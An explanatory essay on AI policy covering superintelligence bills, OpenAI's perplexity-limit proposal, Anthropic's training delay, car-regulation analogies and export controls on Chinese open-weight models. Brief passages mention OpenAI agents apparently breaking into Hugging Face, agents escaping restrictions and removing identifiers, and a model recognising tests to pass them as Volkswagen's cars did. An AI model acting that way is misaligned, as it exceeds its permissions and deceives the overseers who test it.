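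Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The bill's reach depends heavily on which traits count as precursors, and the magazine Reason argued that it would criminalise today's AI. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

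Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would measure that process without limiting it. CAISI would track how well models do AI research by themselves and could ask companies how much work they complete without human review (Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Officials could not enforce a ban like Casar's without this kind of information.

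### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, or small piece of text, across a vast collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures the model's errors on text that developers kept out of training:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, the same as guessing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

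Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He published OpenAI's own scores for the first time, although they help competitors see where the company stands. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Small changes in the score can go with large changes in ability. Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

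Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve. If the whole industry has to reach the milestone, a company with excellent monitoring will still have to wait for the others.

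Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute ceiling. Perplexity improves whether a developer uses more chips or better pretraining methods, so officials would not have to keep tightening the limit to account for more efficient pretraining.

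Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own scores, but saw serious drawbacks in using the measure as a limit. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He also pointed out that companies could game the measure, and that the published scores are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own code.

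Kaplan's example is two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The Rupture Brief reports that both have a loss near 0.904, but that o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores, although they were released almost three years apart. A cap set at GPT-4's pretraining score in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, though a change in how the company divides text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

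Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure the size of this gap with 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimated how much their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen among models with the same perplexity. The answer was 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall:

6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52%

On that evidence, Ivanov concludes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. His margin of error runs from 35% to 75%, and he warns that the result may not hold for closed models, especially if a cap pushed companies to concentrate on later training.

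Making scores comparable across models looks easier than Kaplan suggests. Ivanov scored all 19 models on the same texts, adjusting for their different tokens, and the choice of texts made little difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a third party could create a shared test fairly easily.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about companies gaming the test. A company could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch such a crude trick, but they would have to read a company's code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve over time. That seems right as long as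 nobody mistakes a limit on pretraining for a limit on capability.

### Anthropic's training delay

While companies discussed shared limits, Anthropic slowed down on its own. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic set its own safety condition and can end the delay once it judges that condition met, so the delay is closer to a private licence than to a cap.

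Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its other research during the delay, so much of the work that leads to stronger models goes on. The delay may therefore hurt Anthropic and still make little difference to the risk.

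The same model suggests that waiting before using each new model for AI research would delay automation more than Anthropic's delay of a single training run. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Lifland estimates that if companies did this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland estimates would postpone these milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, but the larger effect is plausible because a waiting period applies to every new model and slows the process by which one model helps to build the next.

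### Enforcement, lost benefits and defectors

Voluntary delays are hard for outsiders to check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions, and that companies should use the extra time to install serious controls. Anthropic had said that a pause would require the participation of the leading developers and a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company mentioned arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers, so inspectors would need records of what its chips were doing.

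A cap also takes away benefits from everyone, including developers whose next model would have been harmless. The loss is smaller than a total ban on AI would cause, because people keep the models they already have. As an illustration, suppose a one-year freeze cost users $100 billion in improvements they would otherwise have enjoyed, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The freeze would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point:

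$100 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1%

A year's pause will be easy to accept for people who think the danger is high and that a year of safety research would reduce it a good deal. But if companies spend the year waiting, the risk may be the same when they start again. The strongest reason to prefer a licence is that it can let a useful model through when the evidence is good, which a strict cap cannot do.

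Defection is the most serious problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all might prefer that everyone slowed down. A law can change this within one country if the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating, but it cannot bind foreign companies. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. He considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead.

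Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, which no country can achieve alone. He therefore thinks the United States should pause now to show it is serious, then try to negotiate a deal with China. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

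Long caps also make cheating more rewarding. If researchers keep finding better training methods that nobody may use, those improvements accumulate. In the earlier example of threefold gains each year, a company that broke a two-year freeze could train a model with nine times the effective compute of the last legal one, without buying more chips. Larsen and colleagues point out that thieves could also steal the unused methods, or insiders could leak them. They still think a temporary delay can be worthwhile if the benefit of the extra time outweighs the risk from faster progress later. Loosening the cap in small steps, as Pachocki's milestones might allow, would reduce that risk because companies would never have years of unused improvements to apply at once.

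## The comparison with vehicles and drivers

Few governments cap the number of cars, although cars kill far more people than nuclear reactors or explosives. Most governments let almost any adult buy a car, but regulate how companies build cars and how people drive them.

In August 2026, David Sacks said a new agency to regulate AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences and number plates. He was replying to Dario Amodei, who had defended Anthropic's support for regulation against Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker. Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Kahn answered that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that regulation is not the main reason the car industry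 has so few companies. He added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants competing under food-safety rules.

Both men chose an awkward example, because a DMV doesn't test new car designs and American carmakers don't need official approval of a car's safety before they sell it. Kahn's examples show that a regulated industry can stay competitive, but they don't answer the point about queues, because a wait for a driving test doesn't delay a product launch. Sacks's objection applies only if officials have to approve each model, but in that case it is serious. A carmaker can sell the same design for years, while Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* points out that AI developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a six-week queue uses up nearly a quarter of it.

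In September Sacks said that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, and that the companies should stop asking for an approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims of a defect will not need to prove that the maker was careless. But cars are a poor argument for relying on liability alone, because American carmakers face lawsuits over defects and must also meet federal safety standards.

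Amodei had made the comparison himself in June, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is at present most like "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it. He would let the government block models only because of four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He expects that the most powerful systems may later need rules closer to those for nuclear materials.

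### Six controls on the road

Road safety depends on several controls that cover for one another's weaknesses:

- Vehicle standards set requirements for brakes, seat belts, airbags and other equipment.
- Driver licences show that a person has reached a minimum age and passed a test.
- Number plates let police and victims trace a car to its owner.
- Compulsory insurance makes some money available to victims even if the driver has none.
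- Road rules limit what a licensed driver may do in an approved car.
- Recalls make the manufacturer repair a fault it discovers after selling the car.

People usually treat the AI model as the vehicle, the user as the driver and the deployment setting as the road. The comparison works better for some controls, and some kinds of AI, than for others.

| Control | AI counterpart | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight model altered by its user | Autonomous agent |
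|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle standards | Safety tests of the model | Practical, if testers also check updates | Cover the original but not the altered copy | Must also cover the agent's tools and permissions |
| Driver licence | Checks on the user | The host can turn people away | Nobody is in a position to check | The user sets the task but does little of the driving |
| Number plate | A record linking activity to a person | Accounts and logs | The user can remove it | An identifier, if the agent can't discard it |
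| Insurance | Cover for harm to others | The host can buy it | Practical for businesses only | Practical, but hard to price |
| Road rules | Laws against fraud, hacking and so on | Apply to user and host | Apply to the user, if police can find them | May leave nobody clearly at fault |
| Recall | Repair or withdrawal | Immediate | Voluntary | Immediate if a company hosts it |

A hosted chatbot is more like a taxi than a private car. The company owns and maintains it and can refuse customers, who only say where to go. Taxi passengers don't need licences because they don't drive, and it would be just as pointless to test everyone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Checking users makes more sense when the model gives them direct control over something dangerous, as in the approved-access programmes for security professionals.

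The user of an altered open-weight model is more like someone who has modified a car at home. The law usually allows this but forbids driving an unsafe car on a public road. A similar rule for AI could let people alter models freely and punish those who deploy dangerous versions. It would work on businesses, which have customers and premises. It would work much less well on anonymous users, because police can stop an unsafe car on the road but can't see a model running in someone's home. Modifying a car also changes only that car, whereas someone who strips the safeguards from a model can post the result for everyone.

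Agents need an identifier that works like a number plate. After Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. An identifier attached to everything the agents did might have shortened that time. But agents able to escape OpenAI's restrictions might also be able to remove their identifiers.

### Self-certification and type approval

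In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes them. Manufacturers must meet the standards and certify that they have done so, as described in NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. The agency buys some cars from dealers and tests them, investigates defects and can order recalls, but under this system, called self-certification, the manufacturer can sell the car without waiting for any of these steps.

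The European Union uses type approval for cars. A manufacturer takes a new design to a national authority, which checks it with the help of an approved testing laboratory. If the design passes, the manufacturer may sell any number of matching cars throughout the EU. It must also show that the cars it produces still match the approved design.

Only type approval, which the EU requires for cars, resembles a licence to release an AI model. The EU and the US each seem to be considering for AI the approach the other takes to cars. The EU lets developers release general-purpose models without permission, while the MONITOR Act in the US Senate would require approval first. American carmakers certify their own cars, but the government writes the standards they must meet, including how well brakes must work. Under American state laws on frontier AI, developers write their own safety plans.

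There is no good evidence that type approval makes cars safer. The EU has fewer than half as many road deaths per person as the US, but Americans drive more, and the two places differ in their roads, speeds and vehicles. Approval before sale can also fail. Volkswagen built diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars passed in Europe and in the US, where emissions rules, unlike safety rules, require a certificate before sale. Researchers uncovered the fraud by measuring pollution on the road. An AI model that could recognise a test might pass in the same way, so officials would need to keep testing it in ordinary use after approving it.

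Smith's safety-case proposal combines the two systems. Once the agency accepted the developer's argument, the developer would certify that the product matched it. The developer could also describe what it would do as it learned more from the product's use. Officials would not have to check every technical detail, but they would still need to understand the argument well enough to notice what was missing.

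### A vehicle that is also the driver

A driverless car doesn't fit the division between testing cars and testing people. Alex John London and David Danks of Carnegie Mellon University argue in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that such a car needs approval both as a vehicle and as a driver, and that the two kinds of approval have always rested on different grounds.

Vehicle standards depend on officials knowing the conditions in which a part will work. A standard can set a car's maximum stopping distance because the test specifies the road and the speed. A driving test covers only a short route, but examiners assume that a person who handles it can also cope with snow, roadworks or a child chasing a ball. That assumption is reasonable for people, whose general abilities are familiar, but it is unsafe for software, which may drive perfectly on the test route and then misread an unusual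 junction.

In older cars a human judges the situation, for example by deciding whether traffic is light enough to use cruise control. A driverless car has to recognise the situation itself, and its designers can't list every situation in advance. London and Danks doubt that anyone could write an ordinary performance standard for this ability.

They therefore propose that officials approve an "ensemble", meaning the hardware, the software and the conditions in which the developer expects them to work. Their example is a delivery truck that travels between an airport and a few depots on controlled roads. If the company starts sending the same truck to any address in a city, the ensemble has changed and needs a new assessment, even though the hardware and software are the same.

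Approval would come in phases, much as it does for drugs:

1. The developer tests the vehicle in simulations and on closed tracks, looking for the conditions in which it fails.
2. It tries the vehicle on real roads under close monitoring, starting in easy conditions and moving to harder ones.
3. Trained engineers supervise ordinary use and record each time they have to intervene.
4. The regulator approves the vehicle for the conditions in which it has met the safety target, and continues to collect data.

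London and Danks consider a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" fairly uninformative, since the miles may all have been easy. They want tests designed to cover particular conditions. The regulator would have access to all the developer's data, keep trade secrets confidential and be able to order changes after approval.

London and Danks admit that their proposal would slow development and might lead to regulatory capture. It also exposes people to an experiment they never agreed to join, since pedestrians can't opt out of a road test the way patients can decline a drug trial. They reply that some learning on real roads is unavoidable, and that a regulator able to stop the experiment is better than no regulator.

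London and Danks's argument suits AI agents well. The same model might answer questions in one product and control a company's email, bank account and servers in another. By their reasoning, those are different ensembles, and approval of one shouldn't cover the other. Officials could approve an agent first for work that people check and can easily reverse, then for work with more serious consequences. Approving uses in stages is more practical than asking whether a general-purpose model is safe for every use. It is much less useful for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can put it into a new ensemble that no official has seen.

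### Who answers for a driverless car

Some recent laws have begun to treat the company behind a self-driving car as its driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road. The authorisation may cover only some places or conditions, such as motorways. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives and show that it has the money and competence to do so.

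The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, that person has committed no offence. They must still be fit and qualified to drive, and must take over when the car signals them to. If they ignore the signal, responsibility returns to them after a short transition. If a car has no user-in-charge, as with a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Ministers must aim for a standard of safety at least equal to "careful and competent human drivers". A company that hides safety information from ministers can face criminal charges.

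An earlier law, passed in 2018, requires the insurer to pay the injured person first if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the company at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside the software. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole 2024 Act in the second half of 2027.

California's DMV already licenses driverless cars, with separate permits for testing with a human driver on board, testing without one and commercial use. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Within weeks, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Its competitor Waymo kept its permits and has expanded since.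 One case can't prove that the system works, but in this one the DMV suspended a company it considered unsafe while the rest of the industry kept operating.

A similar division of responsibility would suit hosted AI agents. The company would be responsible for what the agent did by itself, and the user for giving unlawful instructions or ignoring a clear request to step in. The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act moves toward this division. For an altered open-weight model, it may be fairest to hold whoever alters or runs it responsible in the company's place, although that person, like an uninsured driver, may have no money to pay damages.

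### What road regulation achieved

American roads have become much safer since 1966. That year, 5.50 people died for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). By 2024 the figure was 1.19, and NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025, which would be an 80% fall from 1966.

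But the rate had already fallen from 21.02 in 1923 to 5.50 in 1966, before there were any federal safety standards. It fell by an average of 3.1% a year over that period, compared with 2.7% a year since, so the long decline doesn't by itself show that the 1966 Act worked. However, the rate rose by 12% between 1961 and 1966, so the earlier decline might not have continued without the Act.

NHTSA has estimated the effect of the standards directly. It calculates that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. If Americans had died at the 1966 rate in 2019, there would have been about 179,000 deaths. The actual number was 36,355, a difference of about 143,000:

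40,000 ÷ 143,000 = 28%

Even by NHTSA's own figures, vehicle standards account for little more than a quarter of the improvement. Better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving probably explain much of the rest. NHTSA puts the benefits of the standards at $17.3 trillion and their costs at about $1 trillion (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024). The agency was assessing its own rules, and carmakers would have added some of the equipment anyway, but the standards would still be worthwhile if NHTSA had overestimated their benefits several times over.

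The economist Sam Peltzman, who had criticised the 1962 drug law, thought the benefit might be close to zero. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that drivers who feel safer take more risks, so equipment that protects them in a crash may also lead to more crashes. He found that the extra crashes roughly cancelled out the protection. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), he called the study "a primitive piece of work", but said his critics still accepted the basic theory and disagreed about the size of the effect.

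Later studies mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman had. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) repeated the analysis with better data and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but much less than the protection the equipment gave. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993), however, estimated an effect large enough to matter, though it could not measure the effect precisely.

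Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* tested the theory more directly by studying American seat belt laws from 1983 to 1997. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists don't wear seat belts, so more belt use in cars can affect them only by changing how people drive. If Peltzman was right, more of them should have died as belt use rose. The study found no statistically significant increase. It also accounted for people being more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which some earlier work had overlooked. It estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the 5,536 the government expected.

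Even the findings in this literature may be less certain than they appear. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most studies can't establish cause because they rely on police reports of crashes, which leave out every crash that a safety measure prevented. This criticism applies less to Cohen and Einav, who compared death rates across whole states. But researchers still disagree about how much good seat belts have done, after fifty years and millions of accidents, so proof that an AI rule works is unlikely to come quickly.

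Peltzman's idea may also apply to AI. If people give an agent their passwords and stop checking its work because it has an official certificate, some of the safety gain will disappear. Regulators could watch for this by measuring harm among users as well as test scores.

### Do driver licences work?

A driving test mainly checks competence, which is not the greatest worry with AI. Somebody planning a cyberattack could pass an exam on responsible AI use and then carry out the attack. Explosives permits, which involve background checks, are a better model for preventing deliberate misuse.

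Driver training may do little even to prevent accidents. In a trial that began in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s, researchers randomly assigned about 16,000 teenagers to a long driving course, a short one or none. The courses produced no lasting fall in crashes.

Graduated licensing has a better record. New drivers first practise with an adult, then drive alone with restrictions, such as limits on driving late at night or with several friends, before they get a full licence. In 2011 Kelly Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Crash rates among 16-year-olds fell in every place they examined, typically by about 15% in the first year.

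But some of the danger may only have moved to a later age. Scott Masten and colleagues, also in 2011, compared American states and found that the strictest schemes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. There was no clear change across all drivers aged 16 to 19. One possible reason is that some teenagers waited to drive until the restrictions no longer applied to them, and so started with less practice.

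The closest AI equivalent to graduated driver licensing is to give new agents, or new customers, limited permissions and expand those permissions after a period of safe use. The evidence from driving suggests that such limits reduce harm while they apply. The benefit lasts only if people learn something in the meantime, so three months on trivial tasks wouldn't justify letting an agent run a power station.

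### Where the comparison breaks down

One car crash harms few people. In 2023 the US had 37,654 fatal crashes, according to NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes*, and 40,901 deaths, or about 1.1 deaths per fatal crash. This is why the country can let carmakers sell first and repair later. Suppose a million cars share a fault that gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a death in a year. Now suppose an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping somebody kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is the same:

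cars: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 deaths a year

AI model: 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 deaths a year

After ten years, investigators would have about 100 deaths to help them find the fault in the cars, while the AI model would have a 99% chance of a perfect record. Officials therefore can't rely on accident statistics to detect the risk of rare disasters, which strengthens the case for approving the most dangerous models before release. For ordinary harms such as bad advice and faulty code, the car system of standards, recalls and lawsuits should work well, which supports Sacks's view that most AI doesn't need to queue for approval.

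Another difference is that AI models, unlike cars, can be copied. Number plates, inspections and recalls all depend on each car being a single object that someone can find. Copying makes hosted AI easier to regulate than cars, because a developer can repair every user's model at once, while many owners of recalled cars never bring them in. Developers lose this advantage when they publish a model's weights, because they can't repair the copies other people download. This supports checking a model before its developer publishes the weights, but critics of licensing can also point out that a banned file is much easier to hide than a banned car.

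Car standards also came after decades of accidents. FHWA's yearly figures add up to nearly 1.5 million deaths on American roads from 1900 to 1965, before Congress acted. By then engineers knew a good deal about how people died in crashes and which parts of a car injured them. AI regulators have no such record. Opponents of detailed rules can fairly say that officials would be guessing, and Amodei gives the same reason for having asked only for transparency in 2023 and 2024. Maheshri and Winston likewise warn against requiring new driving technology on the basis of weak estimates. Supporters of regulation can answer that 1.5 million deaths are far too many to accept in exchange for good data. A sensible compromise is to collect incident reports from all large developers now, write standards that officials can easily revise, and require approval before release only for the few dangers that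 might cause irreversible harm.

Finally, cars were never closed to the public. People were already driving them when governments introduced licences, and South Dakota didn't require one until 1954. By contrast, the developer of a frontier model starts with sole control of it, so society can widen access in stages and stop if something goes wrong. That favours caution about publishing weights. But driver licensing also supports wide access in one important way, because a DMV must give a licence to anyone who meets the published requirements, whatever the clerk thinks of the applicant or their plans for the car. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such duty to the people who apply to use their restricted models.

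## National controls and models published abroad

A country can stop an unapproved foreign car at the port, but it has no such checkpoint for model weights. On a one-gigabit internet connection, anyone could download all 1.56 terabytes of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours. This is the basis of a common objection to national licences and caps: if people can download a comparable model from another country, a control at home costs the country benefits and removes little risk. The objection has three premises:

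1. Foreign models are level with domestic ones or close behind them.
2. Their developers will keep publishing the weights.
3. The people who would do harm can obtain and run those weights.

The first premise is true, but only after a delay. The leading open models, most of them Chinese, are several months behind the best American models at hacking. Keeping the weights of the strongest American models private therefore delays public access to that level of hacking ability. Refusing to license an American open model adds no delay if a stronger Chinese one is already online.

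Suppose an American developer wants to publish a model in January that would add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and a Chinese company will publish an equal model in June. Blocking the American release avoids five months of the added risk:

0.2 × 5/12 ≈ 0.08 percentage points

But the benefit lost is smaller too. If users value having their own copy at $3 billion a year, they lose $1.25 billion before the Chinese model arrives. The licensing country's lasting loss is mostly in business and influence. A Just Security article on American AI power argues that shutting down American open models "would redirect the global spread of open AI toward Chinese models".

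The third premise holds for anyone who can afford to rent the hardware.

### Whether Chinese models will stay open

The second premise depends mainly on the Chinese government. If it stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, few others could take their place. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes the French company Mistral as the closest thing to a frontier-class open-weight developer outside the United States and China.

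On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with the many people who took the speech as a promise that Chinese models would stay open. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed.

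So far, openness has served China well by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, attracting investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and pressuring American companies to lower their prices. Webster adds that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve many customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets others run the models on their own hardware, so American chip controls may be one reason Chinese models are open.

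Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, because the government already checks internet users' identities and monitors their posts. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds. In July the Commerce Ministry was reportedly in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting exports of model weights, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

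China's government published draft rules on 16 October that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The prohibited group includes the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that officials say the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

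The draft treats open and hosted models differently. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

Companies must register exports of the listed technologies even before the list is final. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). ChinaTechNews also calls the registration an approval, so it is unclear whether officials could have refused.

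Chinese companies can therefore still publish strong models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro after the draft appeared. But officials now have a regular opportunity to stop a release. The second premise is true today but could quickly become false.

### The dispute of July 2026

The US government had considered action against Chinese AI companies before Kimi K3 appeared. One option was to add them to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. In June a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

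Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that stole from American companies. He also said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that the US had no detailed safety standards for its own models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of building a platform to distil American models on a large scale. Reports spread that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

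In Nvidia's open letter, published on 24 July, the signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas. OpenAI and Google joined that weekend. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories by the following Tuesday, still not including Anthropic or Amazon.

Anthropic's absence led David Sacks and others to accuse it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Dario Amodei then issued a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. He denied that the company wanted a ban on open-weight models and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety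 tests for all sufficiently capable models.

### Who a ban on business use would affect

Amodei's main argument against the ban was that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A bank's lawyers would make it stop using Kimi K3, but a ransomware gang, which already breaks the law, would ignore the ban and could download the same file from a foreign website. A ban would therefore stop many harmless users and very few dangerous ones from using the model.

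American developers of closed models would gain the most from a ban. Amodei acknowledged that it would protect them from competition, though he denied that this was his aim. Their customers would pay more. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices, and warns that other countries might retaliate. Researchers would lose too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

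The case for narrow bans in government is stronger. Officials may reasonably worry about hidden faults in software that controls sensitive systems, and they can decide what they buy. Congress has already ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Sharma (2026) observes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing, and doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful.

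### What export law can reach after publication

Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List would restrict its models less directly than a ban, because the list mainly limits what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) nevertheless reports that listing Chinese developers would have effectively barred US companies from using their models without a licence. The effect would probably be stronger on the large hosting companies that need a separate agreement with Moonshot than on people who simply download the weights and have no such agreement, because cutting off dealings could stop the hosts from offering Kimi K3 lawfully.

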